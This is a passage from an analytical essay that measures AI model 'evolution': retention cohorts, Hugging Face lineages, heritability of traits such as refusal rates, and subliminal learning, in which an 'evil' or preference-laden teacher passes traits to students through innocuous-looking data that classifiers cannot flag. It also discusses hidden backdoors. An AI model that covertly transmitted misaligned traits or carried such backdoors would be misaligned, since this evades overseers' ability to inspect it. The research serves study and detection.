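*s* combines the effects of gaining new users and losing existing ones. Suppose two models have the same number of users and both grow by 5 percent a week. The first keeps 95 percent of its users each week and gains new ones equal to 10 percent of its base. The second keeps 60 percent and gains 45 percent. The *s* between them is zero because they grow at the same rate. But if both stopped attracting new users, the first would have 86 percent of the pair's remaining users after four weeks.

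OpenRouter's retention data are grouped by cohort, meaning the users who first tried a model in the same period. Aubakirova and colleagues found that most cohorts shrank quickly, with a few exceptions. About 40 percent of the users who first tried Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 were using that model five months later, far more than in later cohorts. For GPT-4o mini, only the July 2024 launch cohort had good retention. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick had no cohort with good retention.

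Aubakirova and colleagues call this the "Glass Slipper" effect. They think a new model is sometimes the first to solve a problem certain users have, and those users build their systems around it and stay. That's plausible, but the early cohorts may also contain different kinds of users. Borri and colleagues found that 6.9 percent of experienced OpenRouter users were still active on a model in the twelfth week after trying it, compared with 4.4 percent of less experienced users. If experienced users try new models first, launch cohorts will last longer even when the model suits everyone equally well. Comparing early and late cohorts of equally experienced users would help distinguish between the two explanations.

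Some DeepSeek cohorts shrank and then grew again. For example, retention among people who first used DeepSeek R1 in April 2025 rose around the third month. Aubakirova and colleagues infer that these users tried alternatives and found DeepSeek better, but a price change or trouble at a competitor could also have brought them back. Borri and colleagues count a user as retained in a given week if the user is active then or in any later week up to the twelfth, so their retention curves can't rise and can't show such returns.

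Definitions also explain much of the difference between the studies' headline figures. Borri and colleagues found that only 5.4 percent of people who tried a closed model and 4.8 percent of those who tried an open one were active on it in the twelfth week. Being active in a given week is a stricter test than being active at some point in a month. These figures also average over all cohorts, while the 40 percent figure comes from two of the best.

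With cohorts, one can estimate a separate coefficient for retention. For two cohorts of equal size, it is the logarithm of the ratio of their retention rates, divided by the time since they started. For closed and open models, this gives ln(5.4/4.8)/12, or about 0.01 per week. The differences between developers are larger. In the twelfth week, 12.8 percent of new users of Anthropic's models were still using one of them, compared with 6.4 percent for Meta's, which gives 0.058 per week. The estimate depends on the week chosen, because DeepSeek kept the most users for the first five weeks and Anthropic from the sixth.

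A company with better retention can still end up with fewer users. Borri and colleagues' cohorts contain about 0.5 million accounts for Anthropic and 2.1 million for DeepSeek. At a retention rate of 12.8 percent, Anthropic would have kept about 64,000 accounts to the twelfth week, while DeepSeek would have kept about 134,000 even at Meta's lower rate of about 6.4 percent.

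## Measuring descendants, heritability and mutation in model family trees

Researchers need family trees to learn which models developers build on and what the new models keep from the old, because usage data can show only which models people adopt. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) assembled these trees from the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, using the parent models that uploaders declared.

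### Children and whole lineages

One of these trees begins with Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM. It had 146 derivatives when Laufer and colleagues collected their data. Only 18 were direct children, 5 fine-tuned and 13 quantized. The other 128 all descend from two of the fine-tuned children.

Granite's fitness is therefore 18 if we count children and 146 if we count the whole lineage. A base model with 30 quantized copies and no grandchildren would rank above Granite by number of children but far below it by lineage size. The number of children fits the Price equation, which covers one generation at a time. Lineage size is a better guide to long-run influence, but it includes 128 derivatives whose developers started from one of Granite's descendants, perhaps because of traits that Granite itself lacked.

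Laufer and colleagues say that quantized copies and adapters (small files of changes that users load on top of a model's original weights) are generally far less likely to have offspring than fine-tuned models. None of Granite's 13 quantized children had any. An analyst who can see only direct children should therefore count the fine-tuned ones separately.

Most recorded lines of descent are short. The fine-tuning trees contain 191,072 parent–child pairs, 40,922 grandparent–grandchild pairs and 10,965 great-grandparent–great-grandchild pairs. Since each model in these trees has a single parent, about 21 percent of the fine-tuned models have a recorded grandparent and 6 percent have a recorded great-grandparent. A few lines on the hub run to nearly 40 generations. The true lines are longer than the recorded ones because some parents are missing from the records, but for now most evidence about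 inheritance has to come from parent–child pairs.

### Correcting for age

A model released three years ago has had more time to acquire descendants than one released last month. The simplest correction is to compare models at the same age, for example by counting the children each one gained in its first six months. The hub has also grown, so a model from 2025 had more potential adopters in its first six months than one from 2022. Dividing each count by the number of fine-tuned models uploaded in the same months corrects for this growth.

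Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, instead fit a curve that other researchers had developed for citations of scientific papers:

c(t) = m × (e^(λΦ((ln t − μ)/σ)) − 1)

Here c(t) is the number of fine-tuned models t months after the base model's release, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. μ sets how soon adoption comes, and σ sets how long it lasts. Bhandari and colleagues set m to 1, so a base model eventually has e^λ − 1 fine-tuned models. They call λ "relative fitness", although it is not a ratio to the population's average.

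Suppose two base models both have a λ of 5, a μ of ln 6 and a σ of 1, but one is six months old and the other two years. The younger has about 11 fine-tuned descendants and the older about 97, though both will eventually reach about 147. Comparing raw counts would make the older model look almost nine times as fit.

The curve fits most models reasonably well, but for some the estimated λ is as high as 10⁵ or 10⁷, which would imply more descendants than there are atoms in the universe. Bhandari and colleagues attribute such values to sudden jumps and unusual growth patterns that the curve can't follow. Forecasts from short records are also risky. Bhandari and colleagues used 20 days of data to predict that DeepSeek-R1 would reach 1.3 billion downloads within 75 days, whereas Longpre and colleagues counted 2.2 billion for 851,000 models over five years. The two studies may count downloads differently,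 but the forecast is still hard to believe. Comparing models at the same age avoids this kind of error but gives no forecast.

### An upper limit on selection

Once the counts are comparable, their spread limits how strong selection could have been. The geneticist James Crow divided the variance in offspring number by the square of the average and called the result the opportunity for selection. It equals the variance in relative fitness. *The opportunity for sexual selection and the evolution of non-responsiveness to pesticides* explains that this quantity limits how far selection can shift the average of any trait, measured or not. In one generation, the average can move by at most the square root of the opportunity for selection, in standard deviations of the trait.

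Laufer and colleagues report enough counts to calculate the index, though they don't do so themselves. A model with n children contributes n(n − 1)/2 sibling pairs, and the trees contain 119,795,843 such pairs. These and the 191,072 parent–child pairs give an average of 0.103 fine-tuned children per model and a variance of about 129. The index is therefore about 12,000, and its square root is 110.

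That limit is too high to rule anything out. For example, a yes-or-no trait that half of all models have can move by only one standard deviation before every model has it. Even if developers had picked parents independently and at random, the index would have been about 10, because models average so few children. The actual index is more than a thousand times larger, so a few models attract far more developers than they would if choices were independent and random.

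The index also depends on which models the population includes. Bhandari and colleagues found that 52 of 4,121 base models accounted for 80 percent of fine-tuned models. Those figures imply an index of at least about 50, the value if the fine-tuned models were spread as evenly as the figures allow. The index is much higher for the whole hub because it includes a huge number of models that nobody has built on.

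Crow's index would equal the strength of selection only if every difference in offspring number were due to selection and fitness were completely heritable. *Opportunity for natural selection among some selected population groups of Northeast India* points out that social and cultural factors also affect how many children people have. The developer's reputation and the hub's search ranking probably have a large effect on how many descendants an AI model has.

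### Popularity that feeds on itself

The index may also be large because developers choose models that other developers have already chosen. *"Rich-Get-Richer"?* (2025) models this process on Patreon, a site where people pay creators. In its model, some attention goes to creators at random and the rest in proportion to their existing popularity. The outcome is more unequal when the proportional share is larger.

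When developers favor models that are already popular, a model can appear fitter than an equally good one. As an extreme case, suppose two equally good base models have one derivative each, and every new developer picks one of them with a probability equal to its share of existing derivatives. After many choices, every possible split is equally likely, so half the time one model will have more than three times as many derivatives as the other. If 1,000 developers instead chose independently, the split would almost always be within a few percentage points of 50 to 50.

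Hugging Face displays download counts and likes, so some feedback of this kind is likely, but it is hard to tell how much. Laufer and colleagues found that models with a DOI, a permanent identifier like those of academic papers, get 29 times as many downloads as models without one. A DOI may make a model more visible, or owners may request one for models that are already popular. *Learning From the Best* (2026) compared 66,909 models and found that popular models differ from unpopular ones in their documentation, repository and platform features, and technical features. These differences may not cause the popularity, since a team that documents its model carefully may also have trained it carefully.

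Duplicate uploads of the same weights offer a cleaner test, because differences in their growth can't be due to model quality. Researchers could measure how strongly an early lead predicts later growth among duplicates, then use the result to estimate how much to discount one base model's lead over another.

### The slope on a single parent

Offspring counts give the fitness term of the Price equation, but we also need heritability to know whether the next generation will keep a favored trait. In animals, each parent contributes half the genes, so the slope from regressing offspring trait values on one parent's captures only about half the heritability. Biologists therefore double the slope or use the average of both parents. A fine-tuned model starts with all its parent's weights, much as a bacterium inherits its parent's whole genome, so the slope on that single parent estimates heritability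 without doubling.

To see why, write a parent's trait value as G + E, where G is the part that copying passes on and E is everything else, including measurement error. The child's value is G + E′. If E and E′ are unrelated to G and to each other, the covariance between parent and child is the variance of G, so the slope is

Var(G) / [Var(G) + Var(E)]

which is the heritable fraction of the variation among parents.

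Virologists use the same slope to estimate the heritability of HIV traits. In *Parent-offspring regression to estimate the heritability of an HIV-1 trait*, Bachmann, Turk and colleagues (2017) studied the amount of virus in patients' blood during the long stable phase of infection. They didn't know who had infected whom, so they paired patients whose viruses were genetically similar. The strictest definition of a pair gave heritability estimates of 32 to 46 percent. Looser definitions gave estimates as low as 8 percent, because the paired viruses had more time to diverge. Linking models to distant relatives instead of their parents would lower the slope in the same way.

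Bachmann and colleagues also found that assigning the roles of donor and recipient at random did not change the estimate for viruses. The same may not be true of AI models. The slope is the covariance between parents and children divided by the variance among parents, so swapping the generations means dividing by the variance among children instead. If fine-tuning for different purposes gives the children twice the variance of their parents, swapping them would halve the slope.

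AI models also pass on acquired changes, which complicates the interpretation of the parent-offspring regression slope. *Immuno-epidemiological Modeling of HIV-1 Predicts High Heritability of the Set-Point Virus Load* warns that the slope overestimates the genetic share of a trait when what a patient transmits depends on that patient's own environment. Fine-tuning creates a similar problem because each step changes the weights, and the next child starts from the changed weights. The slope still measures how much of the parents' variation reappears in their children, which is what the Price equation needs. But a slope of 0.8 between fine-tuned models and their children does not mean that 80 percent of the variation comes from the original base models.

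Popular parents can also make the estimate look more certain than it is. A base model with 500 children gives 500 parent–child pairs but only one parent value. Bachmann and colleagues compared the slope with a mixed-effects model, which divides the variance between groups of relatives by the total variance. The two methods gave nearly identical results for pairs, but the mixed-effects model can also handle larger groups and adjust for other influences, such as patients' age or the clinic that treated them. For AI models, the equivalents would be the developer, training software and model size.

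### From mutation rate to heritability

A yes-or-no trait can have a low mutation rate without being highly heritable. If nearly all models have the trait, parents and children will usually agree whether or not the children inherit it. When 90 percent of both generations have the trait, a parent and an unrelated model from the next generation agree 82 percent of the time.

The slope for a yes-or-no trait is the fraction of children with the trait among parents that have it, minus the same fraction among parents that lack it. If a fraction p of both generations has the trait and the mutation rate is m, it equals

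1 − m / [2p(1 − p)]

With a mutation rate of 15 percent, meaning that 15 percent of children differ from their parents in the trait, the slope of the parent-child regression is 0.70 if half the models have the trait, but only 0.17 if 90 percent do. Among 1,000 pairs in the second case, 825 of the 900 parents with the trait have children with it, as do 75 of the 100 parents without it. The trait is therefore only 17 percentage points more common among children whose parents have it (92 percent) than among those whose parents don't (75 percent).

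The formula assumes that gains and losses balance. If all the changes were losses, the same mutation rate could accompany a much higher slope.

| Parents with the trait | Direction of change | Children with the trait, if the parent has it | Children with the trait, if the parent lacks it | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Equal gains and losses | 85% | 15% | 0.70 |
| 90% | Equal gains and losses | 91.7% | 75% | 0.17 |
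| 90% | Losses only | 83.3% | 0% | 0.83 |

All three populations have a mutation rate of 15 percent. In the last one, the trait's frequency falls from 90 to 75 percent in one generation, yet most of the differences among parents still appear among their children. Calculating heritability from a mutation rate therefore requires the full table of parents' and children's traits.

### What changes between parent and child on Hugging Face

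Laufer and colleagues measured mutation in the metadata the hub stores for each model, including its license, its task (such as text generation or image classification) and the languages it supports. The license differed in 14.98 percent of 320,065 parent-child pairs. There are fewer fine-tuning pairs than that, so the count apparently includes other kinds of derivatives. If quantized copies usually keep the original license, the rate for fine-tuned models alone will be higher.

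Most license changes run in one direction. Laufer and colleagues arranged the 20 most common licenses in the order that best matched the changes, and 84 percent moved forward along it. Companies' own licenses, such as those for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, tend to come early in the order, and permissive licenses such as Apache 2.0 later. When a child of a Gemma-licensed model carries a different license, it is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains Gemma's restrictions on use. According to the conference abstract of *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, such changes often violate the parent's license. Laufer and colleagues suggest that pressure toward openness outweighs the fear of legal enforcement. Some uploaders may also have accepted a default or never read the original license.

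The task changes in 23 percent of cases, and 95 percent of those changes follow a single order, roughly from feature extraction through translation and text generation to classification and reinforcement learning. Laufer and colleagues hypothesize that this order may mirror the stages of developing a model.

Because a model can support several languages, the paper allows partial mutations for this trait. The mutation rate for a parent and child is 1 minus the shared fraction, which is the number of languages both list divided by the number that either lists. If the parent lists English, French and German and the child lists only English, the rate is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. (The paper's main text mistakenly calls the shared fraction the mutation rate, but its appendix has the right formula.) Children list fewer languages than their parents, and the changes are overwhelmingly toward English.

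Model cards also get shorter from parent to child. On average, the parent's card is about twice as long, a difference of roughly 5,000 characters. About 30 percent of derivatives have cards containing the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically".

These traits are labels, which can change without any change in the model's behavior. A developer who fine-tunes a multilingual model on English examples may list only English although the model still answers in French. A license isn't a property of the weights. The mutation rates are good evidence of what uploaders declare, but they don't measure how often a model's honesty or caution changes from parent to child.

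Developers keep switching to permissive licenses, so these licenses could spread through the hub without selection. To find out whether selection contributes, one would have to compare how many children permissively and restrictively licensed parent models have.

### Why siblings resemble each other more than their parent

Laufer and colleagues also compared whole metadata records. They turned each record into a list of word frequencies, giving rarer words more weight, and measured how similar the lists were. Related models were much more alike than random pairs. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent were, on average, more similar to each other than either was to the parent.

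If mutations were random, siblings should instead differ more from each other than a child differs from its parent, because siblings are two steps apart on the tree. For example, if each trait has a 15 percent chance of changing during fine-tuning, a child keeps 85 percent of its parent's traits on average. Two siblings both keep the original version of a trait only 72 percent of the time (0.85²), and they will rarely change in the same way by chance.

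Siblings can resemble each other more than they resemble their parent if they change in the same direction, but at least some traits must change in most of the parent's children. Let q be the chance that a child changes a certain trait, always to the same new value. A child matches its parent on that trait with probability 1 − q, and two siblings match each other with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is larger only when q is above one half. For example, if 3 of 20 traits always change in the same way and the other 17 never do, children match their parents on 85 percent of traits and their siblings on all of them.

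Shared tools are a likely reason that sibling models resemble each other more than they resemble their parent. Fine-tuning software writes model cards and adds tags automatically, so developers who use the same software will produce similar records even if they work independently. Laufer and colleagues found the phrases that mark automatic cards in fine-tuned models and adapters but not in merged or quantized ones, which suggests that the phrases come from particular software packages. Siblings also share a tag naming their parent, which the parent itself lacks. If the comparison included that tag, it would make siblings look more alike than parent and child. Comparing model cards instead of metadata gave the same pattern, but automatic text may affect the cards too.

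This matters for heritability because biologists often estimate it from siblings or other close relatives when they can identify too few parents. *Genome-wide identification of lineage and locus specific variation*, a study of how long people carry pneumococcus bacteria, could confidently identify only five cases of transmission, so it compared closely related bacteria instead. It estimated that the bacteria's genetics accounts for 63 percent of the variation in how long people carry them. It cautions that environmental differences, such as vaccination, could affect such an estimate if they correlate with the bacteria's genetics.

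The same method can fail badly on a model hub. Suppose two base models both have handwritten model cards. Developers who build on the first mostly use software that generates cards automatically, so 90 percent of its children have automatic cards. Those who build on the second mostly use other software, and only 10 percent of its children have automatic cards. Differences between the two families make up 64 percent of the variance among the children, so the sibling method gives a heritability of 0.64. But the parents didn't differ, so the children can't have inherited the difference. Comparing only children made with the same software would remove the difference between the families.

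### Behavior after fine-tuning

Researchers have compared the behavior of many models before and after fine-tuning, usually to see whether it makes them less safe. In *SafeTune* (2026), a small Llama model refused 87.0 percent of harmful requests in one test before it was trained on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors, and 57.5 percent afterward. Its score on medical exam questions hardly changed.

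A single pair like this shows the shift between parent and child but not heritability. The slope would be 1 if the same training lowered every model's refusal rate by about 30 points, and 0 if it brought every model to about 57 percent regardless of its starting point. Telling these cases apart requires several parents with different refusal rates.

The shift in safety from a base model to its fine-tuned descendant varies between pairs. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found no significant overall safety benefit from medical fine-tuning. The UltraMedical models were consistently safer than their bases. Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than theirs, and for MedGemma the effect depended on the model's size. The developers used different data and methods, so the comparison can't separate the effects of inheritance from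 those of the developers' choices.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) come closest to making that separation in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They studied 32 cognitive biases, such as the framing effect, in which a model prefers a treatment with a 90 percent survival rate to one with a 10 percent death rate. Each score compares a model's answers to a neutral prompt with its answers to a prompt that might trigger the bias. The researchers fine-tuned each of two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on its own usual instruction data and on the other's. They repeated each of the four combinations with three random seeds, which change details such as the order of the training examples.

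Patterns of bias in the OLMo and T5 models grouped better by base model than by instruction data, which suggests that the biases didn't come mainly from the instruction data. Results were similar for versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned on two shared datasets. This is good evidence that the base model matters, but each experiment compared only two base models. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, so the text they were pretrained on isn't necessarily the cause.

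The same experiment shows a problem with the parent–offspring slope. Before fine-tuning, both base models scored near zero on the three biases that Itzhak and colleagues report in detail. On one of them, the tendency to accept a valid argument more readily when its conclusion is believable, OLMo scored 0.04 and T5 scored −0.03. The developers' own fine-tuned versions scored −0.32 for OLMo and 0.50 for T5. A line through those two points has a slope of about −12, which is meaningless as a heritability. The base models may differ in ways that affect behavior only after fine-tuning, so the parents' scores don't show what they pass on.

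*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) concludes that the tuning that turns a base model into an assistant largely shapes biases toward cues such as a user's stated opinion. Most of the base models it tested rarely followed such cues, and their internal activity contained little trace of the biases. The two studies mostly answer different questions, so both conclusions can hold even though they look opposed. Tuning can produce nearly all of a bias in every model (the intercept, in regression terms) while the base model determines which children end up with more of it (the slope).

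The heritability of values may depend on the type of training. *Value Drifts* (2025) finds that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, sets its stances on value-laden questions. Preference optimization, which trains a model to favor one of two answers, then changes those stances little with the usual datasets, because the two answers in each pair tend to express similar values. When the researchers used pairs that differed more in values, preference optimization could override the stances set by fine-tuning. Heritability therefore needs a separate estimate for descendants produced by each type of training, since an average over both would not describe either accurately.

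Comparing outputs as a whole doesn't solve the problem either. Wu and colleagues prove that a model's descendants have similar "DNA", but their definition of descent already requires any change in behavior to be smaller than a set threshold, so experiments are still needed to measure how much real descendants change.

### Designing a study of behavioral heritability

A proper study would start with several dozen parent models that differ in the trait, such as the fraction of harmful requests they refuse. It would fine-tune each parent on the same datasets with several random seeds, then give parents and children the same test. In a regression of children's scores on parents' scores, the slope would estimate how much of the parents' variation persists, and the intercept would capture the average shift. Differences between seeds would show how much of the children's variation is due to chance.

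The result would apply only to the range of parents and training data in the study. In an invented example, two parents each have one child trained on dataset X and one trained on dataset Y.

| Parent | Child's refusal rate, dataset X | Child's refusal rate, dataset Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% |
| B | 60% | 30% |

Changing the parent shifts the children's refusal rate by 20 points and changing the dataset shifts it by 30, so the parent accounts for 31 percent of the variance among the children. If the two datasets had been more alike and shifted the rate by only 10 points, the parent would have accounted for 80 percent, although A's children would still refuse 20 points more than B's. Bachmann and colleagues make the same point about HIV, where heritability differs between groups of patients. An estimate for AI models should therefore use datasets that resemble the ones developers use.

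Choosing parents from the hub raises a similar problem. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) began with a census of small text models, ranked by number of derivatives, and typically picked three or four fine-tuned versions of each base. It acknowledges that its final set of 14 models favors well-documented ones and isn't a random sample. Ranking by derivatives also selects parents for high fitness, which makes the sample unsuitable for a study relating a trait to fitness. A random sample of parents, including unpopular ones, would avoid this.

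Some parent models can't be scored on the same test as their descendants. A base model that only continues text may neither refuse nor comply in any meaningful sense, and *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) doesn't score its base models for values before post-training. Cattle breeders have a similar problem with bulls, which give no milk, so they judge a bull by his daughters' milk production. An analyst could likewise give each base model the same brief instruction training and use its score afterward as the parent value.

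Noise in the parents' scores lowers the estimated slope. Suppose parents' true refusal rates have a standard deviation of 10 points and the test uses 100 requests. Near a refusal rate of 50 percent, the test has a standard error of about 5 points. Only 100/(100 + 25), or 80 percent, of the variance in the parents' scores then reflects true differences between parents, so a true slope of 0.70 would be estimated as 0.56. Using 1,000 requests would raise the estimate to about 0.68.

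Testing each model with more requests won't remove the variation between training runs. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned groups of five models in nearly the same way to measure the spread in their harmfulness scores. Comparing a single model with its fine-tune can also mislead if the test is small. In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026), a Qwen model gave biased judgments in 6 of 40 pairs of cases that differed only in the patient's demographic details, and its medical fine-tune did so in 13 of 40. If the two models were equally biased, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 11 percent of the time.

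For yes-or-no traits, the effect of errors depends on how common the trait is. *On the Genetic Interpretation of Disease Data* (Bishop and Woolliams, 2010) shows that when fewer than half of animals have a disease, false positives lower its estimated heritability much more than false negatives do, especially if the disease is rare. Suppose 5 percent of models have a hidden backdoor that makes them misbehave when triggered, and the true slope is 0.70. A test that misses 5 percent of the backdoors lowers the slope to about 0.66. A test that finds every backdoor but also flags 5 percent of clean models lowers it to 0.34, because about half of the flagged parents are clean.

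Analysts also have to check that the models still work. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) gives examples of fine-tuned models that answer dangerous questions incoherently, which makes automatic safety ratings unreliable. A model that produces gibberish might be rated safe even though it can no longer refuse or help. Analysts could identify such models by measuring general ability in both parents and children.

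### Merged models

Merged models need a different regression because they have at least two parents. Laufer and colleagues left merged models out of their similarity analysis, partly because they are much rarer than other derivatives. When measuring the depth of family trees, they used only the first parent listed for each merged model. Using one parent is reasonable for measuring depth, but it would distort estimates of heritability.

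Suppose a developer averages two models that refuse 80 and 40 percent of requests, and the merged model refuses 60 percent, exactly the average of its parents' rates. Across many equal merges of unrelated models that follow this pattern, a plot against the first parent's rate alone would have a slope of 0.5, and an analyst might conclude that copying had lost half the variation. Plotting the merged models' rates against the weighted average of their parents' rates avoids this error and gives a slope of 1 here.

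The parents of a merged model are often related, since averaging weights usually requires the same architecture and works best when the models share a base. If the parents' trait values have correlation r, perfect blending gives a slope of (1 + r)/2 on one parent. When r is 0.8, the slope is 0.9, so using only one parent does less harm than it would if they were uncorrelated.

A weighted average of the parents' traits is only a prediction of how a merged model will behave, and it needs testing because behavior doesn't always follow the proportions of the merge. *SafeTune* tried to repair its medical model with task arithmetic, which adds a multiple of the difference between two sets of weights. A carefully chosen multiple of 0.2 raised the refusal rate from 57.5 to 72.0 percent. In a separate run at full strength, the refusal rate fell to 13.5 percent and the medical score fell to 20.7 percent.

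Blending also reduces variation. When developers merge unrelated models in equal parts, the merged models have half the variance of their parents, even if the slope of offspring on parental average is 1. After three rounds of such merging, an eighth of the original variance would remain, leaving selection much less to act on unless fine-tuning added new differences.

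## Measuring transmission through distillation

To distill a model, a developer usually collects the teacher's answers to many prompts and fine-tunes the student to produce the same text. A developer with access to the teacher's next-token probabilities can train the student to match those instead, which gives the student far more information per word. Neither method needs the teacher's weights, so traits can pass between lineages that share no weights. If a teacher hedges its medical advice, a student that learns to reproduce its answers will hedge too. The family trees in the previous section leave out these links because they cover only models built from a parent's weights.

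### The transmission rate

The transmission rate compares the distilled student with a control student. The control starts from the same weights and gets the same training on comparable data from a teacher without the trait.

transmission rate = (distilled student − control student) / (teacher − control student)

Suppose a teacher flatters users in 60% of its answers, the control student in 20% and the distilled student in 35%. The distilled student's rate is 15 percentage points above the control's, and the teacher's is 40 points above it, so the transmission rate is 15/40, or 0.375.

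The distilled student may later become a teacher. If each distillation transmits the trait at the same rate and every control student scores 0.20, the gap shrinks from 0.40 to 0.15, then 0.056, then 0.021. After three distillations, 0.375³, or about 5 percent, of the original difference remains, and the last student flatters users in about 22 percent of its answers. This assumes that nothing else affects the trait. A developer who rewards flattery in later training could bring it back.

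Fine-tuning can shift a trait regardless of who wrote the data, so the student's score before training can mislead as a baseline, although using it saves a second training run. Suppose the student flattered users in 0.40 of its answers at first, and training on any teacher's answers would have lowered this to 0.20. With 0.40 as the baseline, the distilled student's score of 0.35 looks like a move away from the teacher, and the formula gives −0.25. If the student had started at 0.10, the same formula would give 0.50.

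Such shifts are common in practice. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that an untreated Qwen model named the wolf in 8.9 percent of its answers about favorite animals, while one student of a wolf-loving teacher did so in only 1.0 percent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) concludes that preferences do not pass between Qwen and OLMo models, partly because a Qwen student of a dog-loving OLMo teacher named dogs 5.2 percent of the time, against 10.1 percent before training. That comparison can't show whether the preference failed to pass or passed but was outweighed by a general decline. Comparing the student with one trained on a neutral OLMo model's data would settle the question.

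In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) use controls of this kind, with the same prompts, format and filters for both students, and report the difference between the students' scores. Dividing that difference by the gap between teacher and control gives the transmission rate, which can be compared across teachers with strong and weak versions of a trait.

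### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a model can pass a trait to another model through data with no visible connection to that trait, which they called subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) describe the design in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. The researchers tell a teacher model in a system prompt that it loves owls, for example, and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard answers in the wrong format, train a student model on the rest, and ask the student for its favorite animal. They also train a control student on numbers that the same teacher model produced without the system prompt. The original study also used code and written reasoning, and tested for a tendency toward misaligned behavior as well as animal preferences.

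The effect seemed to require related models. Cloud and colleagues found no such transfer between models with independent starting weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarizes the original explanation, which is that if teacher and student start from the same weights, a training step that makes the student's numbers more like the teacher's also tends to move its weights toward the teacher's, and the student picks up the preference as a result.

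Van der Weijden and colleagues confirmed the basic effect in Qwen, training each student on 10,000 filtered answers and repeating the training with five random seeds. The effect was weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral. Preferences for politicians transferred more strongly than preferences for animals, and chess moves transmitted preferences less well than numbers did. For elephants, dogs and tigers, the Qwen students named the animal less often than the controls did, so the transmission rate was negative. A classifier did little better than chance at telling a panda-preferring teacher's numbers from neutral ones, so inspecting the data would not have revealed the preference.

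The results are reported as log-odds ratios, which can rank traits differently from transmission rates. The control student's answers named Donald Trump about 0.06 percent of the time and the distilled student's about 78 percent, a log-odds ratio of about 8.6. If the distilled student had reached only 1 percent, the log-odds ratio would still have been 2.8, but the transmission rate from a teacher that always named him would have been about 0.01. With a teacher that always shows the trait, a rise from 50 to 80 percent has a log-odds ratio of only 1.4 but a transmission rate of 0.6.

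Tang and colleagues tested which shared features matter, mostly with small Pythia models. They measured how much more probability a distilled student gave to the teacher's favorite animal than the student's matched control did. The table shows how many students exceeded every control, and by how much.

| Relation between teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students (percentage points) |
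|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Transmission therefore does not require a common origin, but a common origin greatly increases it. The medians exclude students that failed to beat every control, so a typical student of an unrelated teacher gained even less than the table shows.

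The advantage of a common origin disappeared when Tang and colleagues had students match the teacher's next-token probabilities. The preference then passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. This channel was only partly hidden, because the training text contained no animal names but the teacher's probabilities favored words related to its preferred animal. Transfer dropped sharply once the researchers excluded animal names from the calculation. Customers of a closed model usually see only its text, so the results in the table are probably closer to their situation.

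Swapping teacher and student can also change the result. In the experiments with probabilities, the smallest Pythia model passed its preference to every larger one up to 2.8 billion parameters but acquired little from any of them. A transmission rate therefore applies only to a specific teacher and student. When Tang and colleagues used number sequences to distill between 13 stages of one model's training, they could describe nearly all the variation in transmission as a teacher factor times a student factor, with a correction for how close the stages were. If this also works across different models, researchers could predict rates for pairs they haven't tested.

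### How the training setup changes the rate

Nief and colleagues argued that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA, which trains a small set of changes to frozen weights. The LoRA rank limits how many independent directions the change to each weight matrix can take. Transfer was strongest at middle ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, dispute this. Lower ranks need higher learning rates, and once they tuned the learning rate for each rank, transfer was strongest at the lowest ranks. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favorite animal 87 percent of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3 percent of the time. Penalties that kept the weight changes small strengthened transfer,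 and so did a larger number of distinct examples. Tang and colleagues got transfer without LoRA in a Pythia model, so the artifact claim is too strong. But 87 percent is close to a best case, because Feng and colleagues report each setup at the learning rate that produced the strongest preference.

The system prompt used in the test also affects the result. One of Nief and colleagues' student models named the wolf in 50.4 percent of answers when tested with the system prompt from its training, and in 12.9 percent when tested without a system prompt.

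Training on more data can change both how strongly a trait is transmitted and which trait the student acquires. Dong and colleagues gave a teacher an "evil" system prompt and trained students on its off-task data. AI judges rated the control's answers unsafe on 2.0 percent of test prompts, compared with 10.7, 23.0 and 33.7 percent for students trained on 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 examples. If the teacher always answered unsafely, the transmission rates would be 0.09, 0.21 and 0.32. In their animal experiments, students trained on little data often acquired a preference related to the teacher's, such as a preference for lions when the teacher loved tigers. With 1,000 examples, preference for the intended animal increased more than preference for any other animal for only 2 of 16 teachers, compared with 14 of 16 with 40,000 examples.

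A study that tests only the intended trait can miss much of what the student inherits. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) measured transfer among 30 traits and found consistent clusters of related traits. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), training on number sequences shifted how students represented images. The shift was similar whether the teacher loved, hated or only thought about an animal, which suggests that the concept passed more reliably than the attitude toward it.

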